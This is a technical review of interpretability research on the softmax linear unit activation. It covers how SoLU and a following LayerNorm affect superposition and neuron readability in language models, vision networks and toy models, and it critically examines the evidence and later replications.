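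SoLU(a)ᵢ = aᵢ·exp(aᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

In a layer of two neurons, if the second neuron's input is zero, the first neuron's output is exactly the SiLU of its input. The first neuron's share of the softmax falls as more neurons become active.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the effect with three vectors, shown below with less rounding than in their paper. The last row is not in the paper.

| Pre-activations | After SoLU |
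|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

In the first row, the large values suppress the small ones. The second and third rows compare a feature on one neuron with a feature spread over four, but the spread-out vector starts out shorter. The vector in the last row, (2, 2, 2, 2), has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0), which makes the comparison fair. SoLU reduces the length of the concentrated vector from 4 to 3.79 and that of the spread-out one from 4 to 1.

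These examples have four neurons, but real layers have thousands. In a layer of 3,072 neurons with all the others at zero, a neuron with a pre-activation of 4 outputs only 0.07, because the other 3,071 neurons together take 98% of the softmax. The neuron needs a pre-activation of about 8 to get half of the softmax. Training can increase an active neuron's share by making its pre-activation larger or by pushing inactive neurons well below zero. In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues ran the softmax separately over groups of neurons to avoid communication between processors, and noticed no substantial effect in informal tests.

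### A cutoff relative to the strongest neuron

The denominator is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it cancels when one output is divided by another:

SoLU(a)ⱼ/SoLU(a)ᵢ = (aⱼ/aᵢ)·exp(aⱼ − aᵢ)

If neuron i carries an active feature and neuron j carries only interference, this ratio is the leak as a share of the signal, and it does not depend on the other neurons in the layer. In the earlier example with three directions at 120 degrees, the pre-activations are 1 and −0.5, and the leak is 11% for the softmax linear unit, compared with 18% for GELU, 26% for SiLU and zero for ReLU.

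The larger difference is in positive interference, which ReLU passes in full unless a bias removes it. The next table shows how much interference leaks through when it is a tenth of the signal and there is no bias.

| Signal and interference | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | SoLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.1 | 10% | 6% | 7% | 4% |
| 2 and 0.2 | 10% | 6% | 6% | 1.7% |
| 5 and 0.5 | 10% | 7% | 6% | 0.1% |
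| 10 and 1 | 10% | 8% | 7% | 0.001% |

Larger pre-activations make SoLU a very effective filter but don't help the other three functions here. SoLU's cutoff rises and falls with the largest pre-activation in the layer instead of staying at zero.

However, SoLU can't distinguish interference from a weak but real feature. If two features are present with pre-activations of 10 and 5, the second output is 0.3% of the first, where ReLU would give 50%. Two equally strong features each lose about half of their output, as in the first row of the earlier table. Each feature's output therefore depends on which others are present, which is itself a kind of interference, although it comes from the activation function and not from overlapping directions. The design suits layers in which few features matter at a time. A layer that has to represent many features of different strengths at once would lose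 information, unless a later step can recover the small values.

### Performance

In Elhage and colleagues' preliminary experiments, language models with SoLU and no other change performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. We would expect this if superposition is useful and SoLU prevents some of it, but it isn't strong evidence, because SoLU also shrinks a wide layer's outputs, which could make training harder for reasons unrelated to superposition.

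Adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU removed the penalty. The designers came to believe that this was partly because the LayerNorm lets superposition back in through small activations. They used this version for most of their experiments. They trained models with 1 to 64 layers (about 10 million to 50 billion parameters) and compared each with an otherwise identical baseline without SoLU. To make small differences in loss easier to interpret, they converted them into ratios of model size. A SoLU model would score 2 if it reached the loss they would expect from a baseline twice as large.

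All the SoLU models scored between 0.95 and 1.05, and the largest scored 1.01. In most cases this meant that the loss differed by at most 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3. SoLU and baseline models also did about equally well on seven sets of language tasks, except that SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and the baseline seemed better at TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. The baseline's settings came from earlier work and nobody had tuned them for SoLU, so the comparison may slightly understate SoLU's performance.

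These results show that a model with competition between neurons can perform competitively, but not that it can give up superposition without losing performance, since the version without the extra LayerNorm performed worse.

### Rating neurons by their strongest activations

Some of the designers rated neurons by hand to find out whether they had become easier to understand. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron fired strongly, with red shading to show how strongly. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. Raters judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline at each of five model sizes, in random order and without knowing which model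 a neuron came from.

| Model size | Baseline | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons per model, the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about nine points, so the gap of 25 points is convincing, especially as it recurred at four sizes. The nine-point gap at 64 layers is about what chance could produce. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. They suggest, among other explanations, that neurons in the largest model represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't recognize in two minutes. SoLU may also have less effect in very deep models.

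Before they tried SoLU, the designers had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of any model. With SoLU, they found early neurons that respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans, but not in English. They also found a middle-layer neuron for numbers that count people, and a late one that fires on the token "st" and raises the probability of "rag", which helps spell out "stragglers". In the one-layer model, they could check such interpretations against the weights, because each neuron acts directly on the predictions. For example, a neuron that fires on base64 text, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, also raises the probability of random-looking mixed-case tokens. This check is better evidence than a rating, but it covers only a few chosen neurons.

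Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. The strongest activations show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. The researchers had hoped that such neurons would also tend to be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models built to make large activations monosemantic. They no longer consider the measure a good guide for choosing architectures. In their later work on monosemantic features, they examined examples from the whole range of activations.

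The objection is especially serious for SoLU. A neuron in the layer of 3,072 might have a pre-activation of 8 for one feature and 4 for an unrelated one, with all other neurons at zero. GELU's output for the second feature would be half its output for the first, so the second would show up clearly in the shading. SoLU's output for the second would be under 2% of its output for the first, and a rater would hardly see it. The neuron's pre-activations are the same under both functions, so some of the measured gain could come from a change in what the shading shows rather than in what the neuron represents.

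The differences between raters fit this explanation. Two raters judged roughly 40% of baseline (GELU) neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. The third judged about 20% and 60% interpretable. According to the designers, this rater was less willing to ignore small activations. Such a rater would mark down GELU neurons for weak, unrelated responses that SoLU hides. But the same pattern would appear if SoLU neurons actually had fewer such responses, so we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

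Another limitation of the method affects both kinds of model. Raters saw only snippets in which a neuron fired, so they did not see other snippets in which the supposed pattern occurred but the neuron did not fire. A neuron that seems to respond to all phrases about music may respond to only a few of them.

### SoLU in small vision networks

Hollard and colleagues instead used SoLU to find out which small image classifiers depend on interference. They assumed that SoLU limits interference, added it to several networks and measured how much accuracy fell. They took a large fall to mean that the network had relied on interference.

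They compared three kinds of building block inside one common network, modelled on the image classifier ConvNeXt. The inverted bottleneck, from MobileNetV2 and V3, widens the vector of channels, filters each channel separately in the wider space, and narrows the vector again. ConvNeXt's block filters before it widens. The sandglass block of MobileNeXt is narrow in the middle and filters at its wide ends. In each case, Hollard and colleagues applied SoLU and a LayerNorm to the block's output, just before adding it to the block's input:

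y = LayerNorm(SoLU(F(x))) + x

They trained mostly on CIFAR-10 and tried both LayerNorm and BatchNorm as the block's own normalization. BatchNorm rescales each channel using statistics from a whole batch of images.

| Block | Loss of accuracy with BatchNorm | Loss of accuracy with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck | nearly 50% | 17% |
| Sandglass | 42% | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | 6% | about 1% |

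They conclude that the MobileNet designs depend on interference, that ConvNeXt hardly does, and that BatchNorm makes the dependence worse. Based on this, they built a block that filters at the width of the input and uses LayerNorm. It did better than MobileNetV2 and V3 at small sizes on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

The accuracy figures are striking, but the interpretation depends on SoLU removing interference and doing little else. SoLU also suppresses weak but useful signals, and here it acts on a block's entire output, whereas in the language models it acts on the hidden neurons of an MLP layer. A network could lose accuracy because it needs to update many channels at once, whether or not their features overlap. Hollard and colleagues report no control that replaces SoLU with another function at the same point, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

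Hollard and colleagues measured overlap, and the result doesn't fit their assumption well. For each pair of channels, they took the dot product of the normalized feature maps, the patterns of activation that the channels produce on an image. A value of 0 means that the two maps are at right angles, and 1 means that they coincide. In the ordinary MobileNetV3, most values lay between 0 and 0.5. SoLU aligned the maps more closely, which increased overlap. In ConvNeXt, overlap barely changed. MobileNeXt with BatchNorm already had closely aligned maps in more than half of its layers, and SoLU disrupted that alignment. Hollard and colleagues report that they had at first expected SoLU to increase alignment everywhere, which it didn't.

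In an appendix to *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) make the vision study's finding sound much simpler, writing that it shows bottleneck designs and superlinear activations "exacerbate interference". For superlinear activations, this matches the measurement in MobileNetV3 but not the one in ConvNeXt. It also contradicts Hollard and colleagues' account of SoLU as a way to limit interference. The measurement doesn't quite capture interference either, because two channels can have similar maps when their features tend to appear in the same places, even if a later layer could read each one without error. The vision study therefore doesn't establish that SoLU either reduces or worsens interference in general.

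### Later use in language models

SoLU is not widely used. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls SoLU transformers "uncommon", and none of the open models named earlier uses it. Later studies of SoLU language models have used small ones. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which automatically describes neurons by the token sequences that activate them, chose a six-layer SoLU model because its neurons should be easier to interpret. Bagiński and colleagues looked for features hidden in the small activations of a one-layer SoLU model and found no compelling evidence of them, but this was a hackathon project and they had not checked the results carefully.

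*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a retest. The researchers used a learned linear map to connect the early layers of one trained model to the later layers of another, then measured how much worse the predictions became. Their models had three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters. At every layer they tried, feeding a SoLU model's activations into a GELU model worsened predictions more than the reverse. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, so that GELU activations contain useful information that SoLU activations lack.

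If Brown and colleagues are right, SoLU models may represent fewer features than GELU models even though they perform equally well on standard tests. But the later layers of SoLU models may instead be less sensitive to imperfect input. Connecting a SoLU model to itself reduced performance less than connecting a GELU model to itself, although a perfect linear map would not reduce performance in either case. This lower sensitivity would explain why GELU activations do relatively well in a SoLU model, even if neither kind of activation contains more information. Brown and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for much larger models, and they did not repeat the blinded ratings.

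Researchers can also make a model's internals more readable with other training methods, which make features, weights or attention sparse. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey these methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. One weight-sparse model, in which most connections between neurons are zero, keeps the ordinary GELU. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes one of its neurons, whose pre-activation is high on speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered" and very low on "is" and "are". So a neuron can be readable without a softmax across the layer, although this description, too, relies on strong activations before the paper turns to the weights.

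Special training may not be necessary for some purposes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how language models perform particular tasks, without retraining the models. They found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. This weakens the practical case for changing the activation function, but it isn't evidence that the neurons are monosemantic, because a small set of neurons can matter for a task while each of them also does other things.

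Unlike SoLU, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) try to suppress monosemantic neurons during training. They cite reports that such neurons become rarer as models grow, and expect that suppressing them will improve performance. SoLU's results give this idea only limited support. SoLU alone reduced performance, especially in larger models, but the version with LayerNorm matched its baselines at every size, including sizes at which raters found a much larger number of readable neurons.

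## The view that superposition moves elsewhere: layer normalization after the activation

The LayerNorm that restored the SoLU models' performance may have done so just by correcting the size of the activations. But if the designers are right that it also allowed the models to use superposition again through small activations, SoLU changed where superposition occurred but didn't prevent it.

### Pressure from the data

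The argument for this view assumes, as Elhage and colleagues do, that the training text contains many more useful features than a layer has neurons, and that most of them are rare. Superposition then lets a small network roughly imitate a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. This reasoning doesn't depend on a particular activation function. If a new function discourages spreading features over many neurons, the features remain just as useful, so training will favour any other arrangement that can represent them.

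The toy model supports part of this, because it stored more features as they became sparser, with the same ReLU throughout. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) similarly argues that if features aren't sparse enough, interference cancels any gain from superposition. But the toy model needed the ReLU to use superposition at all. The data determine the potential gain from superposition, but a network can achieve only as much of it as its architecture allows.

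The view therefore also assumes that the network has some other way to pack its features and that training finds it. If there is no other way, performance should get worse instead, which is one interpretation of the results with SoLU alone. A model with less superposition in every layer and no loss of performance would be evidence against the view.

Features could move to several places, including the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues expect the pressure for superposition to be even stronger there than among MLP neurons, because the residual stream has no neuron axes for features to line up with. However, the evidence from SoLU concerns the small activations inside the MLP layer itself.

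The original paper presents the idea that superposition moves elsewhere as a hypothesis, but later summaries of this evidence vary in how certain they sound. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) says that with SoLU, polysemanticity was pushed into other neurons and the LayerNorm "rather than truly eliminated". *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, says that SoLU "can deal with polysemantic neurons". Barez and colleagues write more cautiously that constraining one part of a network may not remove the network's incentive for superposition. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making most of its weights zero.

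### Why the softmax denominator cancels

LayerNorm's output doesn't depend on the scale of its input, so LN(αv) = LN(v) for any positive factor α.

SoLU divides every neuron's value by the same number, Z = Σ exp(aⱼ). On any one input, 1/Z is therefore just such a factor, and

LN(SoLU(a)) = LN(a ⊗ exp(a)/Z) = LN(a ⊗ exp(a))

The network would make the same predictions if each neuron applied x·exp(x) on its own, without the softmax. Elhage and colleagues note that one could train a model this way and switch to SoLU afterwards, which would save the small amount of computation the softmax requires. A very active neuron would still shrink the others, because it raises the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by. LayerNorm would have this effect after any activation function.

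The denominator affects what researchers see, because the designers inspected activations before the LayerNorm. Suppose the pre-activations of four neurons are (4, 0, 0, 0) on one input and (5, 6, 0, 0) on another. SoLU gives the first neuron 3.79 on the first input and 1.34 on the second, while x·exp(x) gives it 218 and 742. The two functions therefore rank the inputs in opposite orders by this neuron's activation, although the two networks make identical predictions.

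In practice the cancellation isn't perfect. The LayerNorm formula in *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, to prevent division by zero. This has little effect when the variance is much larger than ε. But in a layer of 3,072 neurons, half with a pre-activation of 1 and half with −1, the variance after SoLU is only about 0.0000001. If ε is 0.00001, a common setting, LayerNorm brings the vector to only about a tenth of the standard size. With x·exp(x), the variance is about 2.4 and ε hardly matters. A very wide layer may therefore restore small vectors less fully than the equation implies. In the larger SoLU models, both the softmax and the LayerNorm ran over smaller groups of neurons, which reduces the problem.

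### Two tiers of features

An example with four neurons and two features shows what LayerNorm restores. One feature lies on the first neuron and produces the pre-activations (4, 0, 0, 0). The other is spread over all four and produces (1, −1, 1, −1). The table leaves out ε and LayerNorm's learned gain and bias.

| Features present | Pre-activations | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
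| single-neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| spread-out | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| both | (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, −0.002, 0.018, −0.002) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) |

After SoLU, the single-neuron vector has a length of about 3.8 and the spread-out one a length of about 0.63, so SoLU has made the spread-out feature much the smaller of the two. After LayerNorm both have length 2, and the spread-out feature has exactly the form it had before SoLU. (A feature that raised all four neurons equally would get no such rescue, because subtracting the mean would leave nothing. RMSNorm would restore that one too.)

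The single-neuron feature affects the third and fourth neurons equally, so the gap between those two neurons measures how much of the spread-out feature remains. When the spread-out feature occurs alone, the gap is 2 before SoLU, 0.5 after it and 2 again after LayerNorm. When both features occur, as in the last row, the gap is also 2 before SoLU, but it falls to 0.02 after SoLU and 0.01 after LayerNorm. LayerNorm divides the whole vector by a standard deviation that the first neuron dominates, so it can't restore the spread-out feature.

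Elhage and colleagues propose that trained SoLU models contain two tiers of features. Upper-tier features line up with neurons and dominate the layer's output whenever any are active. Lower-tier features are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no upper-tier feature is active, because the LayerNorm enlarges them only then.

The example suggests that the boundary between the tiers is gradual. If the single-neuron feature has a strength of 1 instead of 4, the final gap is 0.49, and at a strength of 2 it is 0.12. The lower tier may also be of limited use, because in a layer with thousands of neurons, some upper-tier feature might be active on almost every token, and lower-tier features would then rarely be usable. Splitting the layer into groups would help, since a spread-out feature confined to one group would be usable whenever no upper-tier feature in that group was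 active. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

If the hypothesis is right, SoLU makes some features easier to study and others harder. The designers worried that a person who looked only at SoLU's output would miss the lower tier completely and wrongly believe they understood the layer. The designers still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many more features than before.

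### The "left/right" neuron

To look for the lower tier, Elhage and colleagues collected text that activated a neuron at levels from weak to strong, and compared the examples taken before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more of the examples taken after the LayerNorm didn't fit the interpretation, especially among weak activations.

One of the researchers then checked this for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly when they describe body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. His sorting was informal and unblinded, so his expectations may have influenced the result, but the team found the effect so striking that they believed it was real.

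Even if this result is real, it doesn't fully establish the hypothesis. LayerNorm enlarges a neuron's activation most on inputs where the whole vector is small. If the neuron responds weakly to unrelated text on such inputs, LayerNorm enlarges those responses whether they carry useful features or only noise. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated responses are larger when they reach the next weight matrix, but not that later layers use them. One could test this by setting the weak responses to zero after the LayerNorm and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. The hackathon project by Bagiński and colleagues, mentioned earlier, does not replace such a test.

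### LayerNorm without SoLU

The extra LayerNorm might also affect how readable neurons are, independently of SoLU. To separate the two effects, Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and rated 60 of its neurons in the same way as the other models' neurons. Its score was about halfway between those of the baseline and the SoLU model.

A score halfway between the two is only about 12 points from either, not much more than the standard error of about nine points. So the LayerNorm alone could explain almost none of the improvement or almost all of it.

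The result also fits slightly poorly with the view that LayerNorm restores superposition, since we might then expect it to make neurons less readable. It doesn't contradict that view outright, because without SoLU no softmax has shrunk the spread-out features, so LayerNorm has much less to restore. But it is unclear why LayerNorm would help. Dividing all neurons by the same number makes them compete, but it doesn't favour a concentrated feature over a spread-out one, as the equal lengths in the example show. With only 60 neurons, the improvement may also be due to chance.

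### Restored performance and restored superposition

Elhage and colleagues call the recovery in performance "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for preferring superposition to other explanations of polysemantic neurons. They reason that performance fell when SoLU discouraged superposition and recovered when LayerNorm made it possible again. But LayerNorm did more than make superposition possible, which weakens this inference.

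SoLU's designers first added LayerNorm because they thought it might fix the scale of the activations and make training easier. Early in training, when pre-activations are small and random, each neuron in a SoLU layer of 3,072 gets about 1/3,072 of the softmax. Near zero, GELU halves its input, so SoLU's outputs are roughly 1,500 times smaller than GELU's. The size of SoLU's output also depends on how many neurons are active. LayerNorm would correct both problems even in a layer with a separate neuron for every feature.

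Shleifer and colleagues provide some evidence for this rival explanation. They added a LayerNorm at the same point in the MLP layer, between the activation function and the second weight matrix, but in transformers with an ordinary GELU. Their design, NormFormer, also normalizes the attention output and adds learned scaling factors. They removed each addition in turn from a 125-million-parameter model and measured the model's perplexity.

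| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All additions | 15.88 |
| Without the LayerNorm in the MLP layer | 16.14 |
| Ordinary transformer | 16.37 |

So a LayerNorm after the activation function also helps when no softmax has suppressed anything. Shleifer and colleagues explain the benefit by the size of the gradients, without invoking superposition. Gradients determine how each weight changes during training, and in transformers that normalize before each layer, they are much larger in early layers than in later ones. In NormFormer's early layers, the new LayerNorm learned smaller gains, which shrink the inputs to the second weight matrix and therefore its gradients. The extra normalization and scaling also allowed the models to train stably at higher learning rates.

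However, lowering perplexity from 16.14 to 15.88 reduces the loss by only about 0.016 nats. SoLU's original penalty was equivalent to shrinking the model by 30 to 50%. If a 5% change in model size changes the loss by about 0.01 nats, as in most of the SoLU comparisons, that penalty would be about 0.07 to 0.14 nats, or four to nine times NormFormer's gain. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and data, but it suggests that the ordinary benefit of a LayerNorm is too small to explain the whole recovery. But SoLU's scale problem is much worse than GELU's, so a LayerNorm could help it more.

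The same figures suggest that the SoLU models had a slight advantage in the performance tests, because Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU with an extra LayerNorm to a baseline without one. If an extra LayerNorm had also improved the baseline by 0.016 nats, SoLU would have been behind by the equivalent of about 8% of model size. The 16-layer model with LayerNorm and no SoLU would have been the right comparison, but they reported only its neurons' ratings, not its performance.

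A better test would replace the LayerNorm with a fixed multiplier that brings SoLU's average output up to the size of GELU's but leaves spread-out features smaller than concentrated ones. If performance recovered, superposition would not be needed to explain the result. If it didn't, superposition would become more plausible, although the network might just need a scale that adjusts to the number of active neurons. Elhage and colleagues report no such test.

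Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces a layer's capacity. If LayerNorm had fully restored superposition, SoLU and GELU models should carry about the same amount of information. In their experiments, connecting a SoLU model and a GELU model in either direction hurt performance more than connecting a GELU model to itself, so they argue that difficulty in training the connecting map can't be the only cause of the drop. This is evidence against LayerNorm fully restoring superposition only if their SoLU models had the extra LayerNorm, and the formula they give for SoLU doesn't include one.

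The derivation shows that LayerNorm can restore features that SoLU has suppressed, and the "left/right" neuron suggests that LayerNorm amplifies small, unrelated responses in trained models. It is plausible but unproven that the models recovered their performance by using this effect for superposition.

### Moving computation from the MLP layer to attention

A change to the MLP layer can also affect other parts of a transformer. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, studied how such changes affect attention, the part that moves information between tokens. They trained single-block transformers on three tasks. The first was adding 7 to a three-digit number, one digit at a time, starting with the ones digit so that the model has to carry. The second was adding two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The third was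 counting how often each token occurred in a sequence of ten.

For each task, Smithline and Mascioli compared an ordinary MLP layer, a gated linear unit and two mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers. An MoE layer consists of several small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only some of them, in this case one of four. The experts in one of the MoE layers were themselves gated. All four designs had nearly the same total number of parameters, and each was trained from five random starts. After training, they set the MLP layer's output to zero and measured how many answers the rest of the model still got right.

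| MLP layer | Adding 7 | Addition modulo 113 | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9% | 1.3% | 11.5% |
| Gated | 9.7% | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| MoE | 44.3% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| MoE with gated experts | 41.7% | 2.6% | 10.5% |

On the first task, attention had clearly taken over part of the computation in the MoE models. Their accuracy varied between random starts, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points for the plain MoE, but not enough to explain the 32-point gap. Even with the MLP layer in place, attention contributed about 60% of the score for the correct digit in these models, compared with about 40% in the ordinary ones. The results on modular addition are harder to interpret because two of the five ordinary models did not solve the task in the time allowed. On the counting task, all the models failed without their MLP layer.

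Smithline and Mascioli then looked for the cause of the shift on the first task. Removing an ordinary MLP layer as narrow as a single expert left 23.7% of answers correct, so about 12 points of the gap came from giving each token fewer neurons. They attribute the remaining 21 points to dividing tokens among experts. A router with random, frozen weights gave 49.1%, about the same as a trained one, so the shift doesn't require a trained router. Sending each token to two experts instead of one reduced accuracy without the MLP layer to 18.7%. Swapping SiLU and GELU changed it by less than three points in every comparison.

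The shift wasn't necessary either. When Smithline and Mascioli froze attention at its random starting weights, all four designs still learned to add 7 perfectly. An MLP layer could therefore do the task, but attention took on more of it during training when each token had access to only part of the layer. This supports the idea that a local change can cause a network to reorganize elsewhere.

But computation can move without superposition moving too. Smithline and Mascioli measured which part of the model produced the right answers, not how many features each part represented or how much their directions overlapped. Attention could take over some of the carrying even if every feature were at right angles to the others. Showing that superposition had moved would require measuring it in both places, in models with and without the change, and finding that it fell in one and rose in the other.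 The intervention also differed from SoLU's, since it limited how many neurons each token could use and left the activation function unchanged. The models were small, and those in the main experiments had no normalization. With RMSNorm, the patterns persisted but the differences shrank.

The gated layers didn't shift work to attention, and in the counting task they seemed to take over work that attention did in the ordinary models. A linear probe could read the counts from the vector entering the MLP layer with 76% accuracy in the ordinary models but only 28% in the gated ones, where the MLP layer did most of the counting.

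The gated layers also had less readable neurons. Networks that learn modular addition often represent numbers as waves, with each neuron following mainly one frequency. Smithline and Mascioli measured what fraction of a neuron's variation belonged to its strongest frequency. The average was 0.34 in ordinary layers and 0.17 in gated ones. The difference is only about twice its standard error, but on the task of adding 7, with 128 neurons in each layer, the fraction was 0.45 in ordinary layers and 0.07 in gated ones. In one gated model they examined more closely, the fraction was 0.36 and 0.37 for the two projections and 0.22 for their product. This makes sense because multiplying two waves produces waves at the sum and the difference of their frequencies.

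Combinations of neurons still represented the frequencies. Along the direction in which the activations varied most, the strongest frequency accounted for 0.49 of the variation in gated layers and 0.41 in ordinary ones. Smithline and Mascioli compare this to a rotation away from the neuron axes, like the 45-degree rotation that makes two neurons polysemantic without superposition. Ten directions captured practically all the variation in a gated layer of 340 neurons, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why individual neurons had become harder to interpret.

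## Does changing the activation function change how much superposition a toy model learns?

Smithline and Mascioli did not measure superposition, which is easier to measure in a toy model, where the weights show the direction of every feature. Several researchers have therefore retrained the toy model with other activation functions in place of ReLU. The weights change a great deal, but the results conflict on which functions produce more superposition. Much of the conflict comes from measures based only on the lengths and overlaps of feature vectors, which don't test how well the model recovers the features.

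### Dimensions per feature

To estimate how many features a model had stored, Elhage and colleagues added up the squared lengths of all its feature vectors, a sum written ‖W‖². In their ReLU models, the vector of a stored feature has a length of about 1 and that of an ignored feature a length of about 0, so the sum is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing the number of dimensions m by this sum gives the dimensions per feature:

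D* = m/‖W‖²

A D* of 1 suggests that each stored feature has its own dimension, and a D* of ½ that two features share each dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became rarer, D* plateaued at 1 and at ½ instead of falling steadily. At ½, the features formed opposite pairs, like A and B in the earlier example.

### Six activation functions

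The most direct comparison is *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, the student project by Lad and Kostolansky mentioned earlier. They trained the autoencoder with ReLU, GELU, SiLU, sigmoid, tanh or SoLU at its output. (Tanh is S-shaped like the sigmoid, but its values run from −1 to 1.) The table combines their results for ten features in five dimensions and for two features in one dimension.

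| Function | Result |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Opposite pairs, at first among the less important features. Above 90% sparsity, nearly all models store both of two features in one dimension. |
| GELU and SiLU | Also opposite pairs, but many models keep a dimension for one feature even at high sparsity. |
| Tanh | Almost the same as a linear model, with the most important features stored separately. |
| Sigmoid | Many small overlaps, at any sparsity above zero. |
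| SoLU | Overlaps between all features at every sparsity. |

Lad and Kostolansky also trained models with 200 equally important features and 20 dimensions, and computed D*. It stuck at 1 and ½ only with ReLU. With tanh it stayed near 1, while with sigmoid and SoLU it reached values that they interpret as nearly 20 features per dimension. They suggest that ReLU differs because it is the only one with a sharp corner, and that GELU and SiLU could make larger models easier to interpret.

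Some of the evidence for GELU and SiLU is the number of features that fall on each hidden dimension. Rotating the toy model's hidden vector changes that number but not the outputs or WᵀW, so the feature overlaps in WᵀW are better evidence.

### Replications that disagree

Two later sets of informal experiments covered 26 functions besides ReLU, including the five above. One reused the original toy-model code and ended with losses between 0.0001 and 0.001. The other tracked superposition during training and ended with losses between 0.001 and 0.01.

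| Function | Student project | Original code | Followed during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | less superposition than ReLU | less than ReLU, but among the most of all functions | slightly less than ReLU and later, but among the most of all functions |
| Sigmoid | a great deal | a great deal, possibly because of a bug | little beyond opposite pairs |
| SoLU | a great deal | more than ReLU at low sparsity, less at high sparsity | among the most of all functions |
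| Tanh | almost none | very little | fairly little |

The descriptions are consistent only for tanh. The two statements about GELU can both be true if ReLU has the most superposition and GELU has only slightly less, but then GELU doesn't keep features apart. The general conclusions also conflict, since one set of experiments led to the claim that smooth functions help superposition and the other to the claim that sharp functions do.

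In both sets of experiments, activation functions with very different amounts of overlap reached similar losses. Raw losses are hard to interpret when features are rare, so this may not mean that a network can give up superposition with little increase in loss. If a feature is present with probability p and its strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of p/3. At 99.9% sparsity, the highest used in the first set, this is 0.0003, so a model that has learned nothing can have a loss in the reported range. More superposition did reduce the loss in these experiments, by up to a factor of ten.

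### Longer vectors count as more features

The figure of nearly 20 features per dimension can't be a count of features, because 200 features in 20 dimensions is at most 10 per dimension. A D* of 1/20 means the squared lengths of the feature vectors add up to 400, so their average squared length is 2 instead of the assumed 1.

Sigmoid and SoLU models need long feature vectors for reasons unrelated to superposition. When all 200 inputs are absent, a sigmoid outputs 0.02 only if its bias is about −3.9. To output 0.98 for a feature of strength 1, it then needs a pre-activation of +3.9, which requires a feature vector with a squared length of 7.8. SoLU divides each output by a sum over all 200 outputs. If one feature is active and the other pre-activations are zero, an output of 1 requires a pre-activation of about 4.15, and therefore a feature vector with that squared length. A SoLU model that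 gave 20 features a dimension each and ignored the rest would have a D* of about 0.24, so it would seem to pack four features into each dimension even though none of its features overlap.

The same problem affects the finding that only ReLU sticks at 1 and ½. GELU needs a squared length of about 1.14 to output 1, so separate features would give a D* of 0.88 and opposite pairs a D* of 0.44. This explains why a GELU model wouldn't stick at 1 and ½, but not why it wouldn't stick at other values.

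Sigmoid and tanh show most clearly how much a function's range matters. They end up at opposite extremes of the comparison, even though they are the same curve at a different scale and height, since tanh(y) = 2σ(2y) − 1. Lad and Kostolansky attribute the difference to the target values, which lie between 0 and 1. Half of tanh's range is negative and therefore useless for these targets. If features could also be negative, ReLU would be at a disadvantage, because it can't output negative numbers.

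Elhage and colleagues also defined a dimensionality for each single feature:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖²/Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

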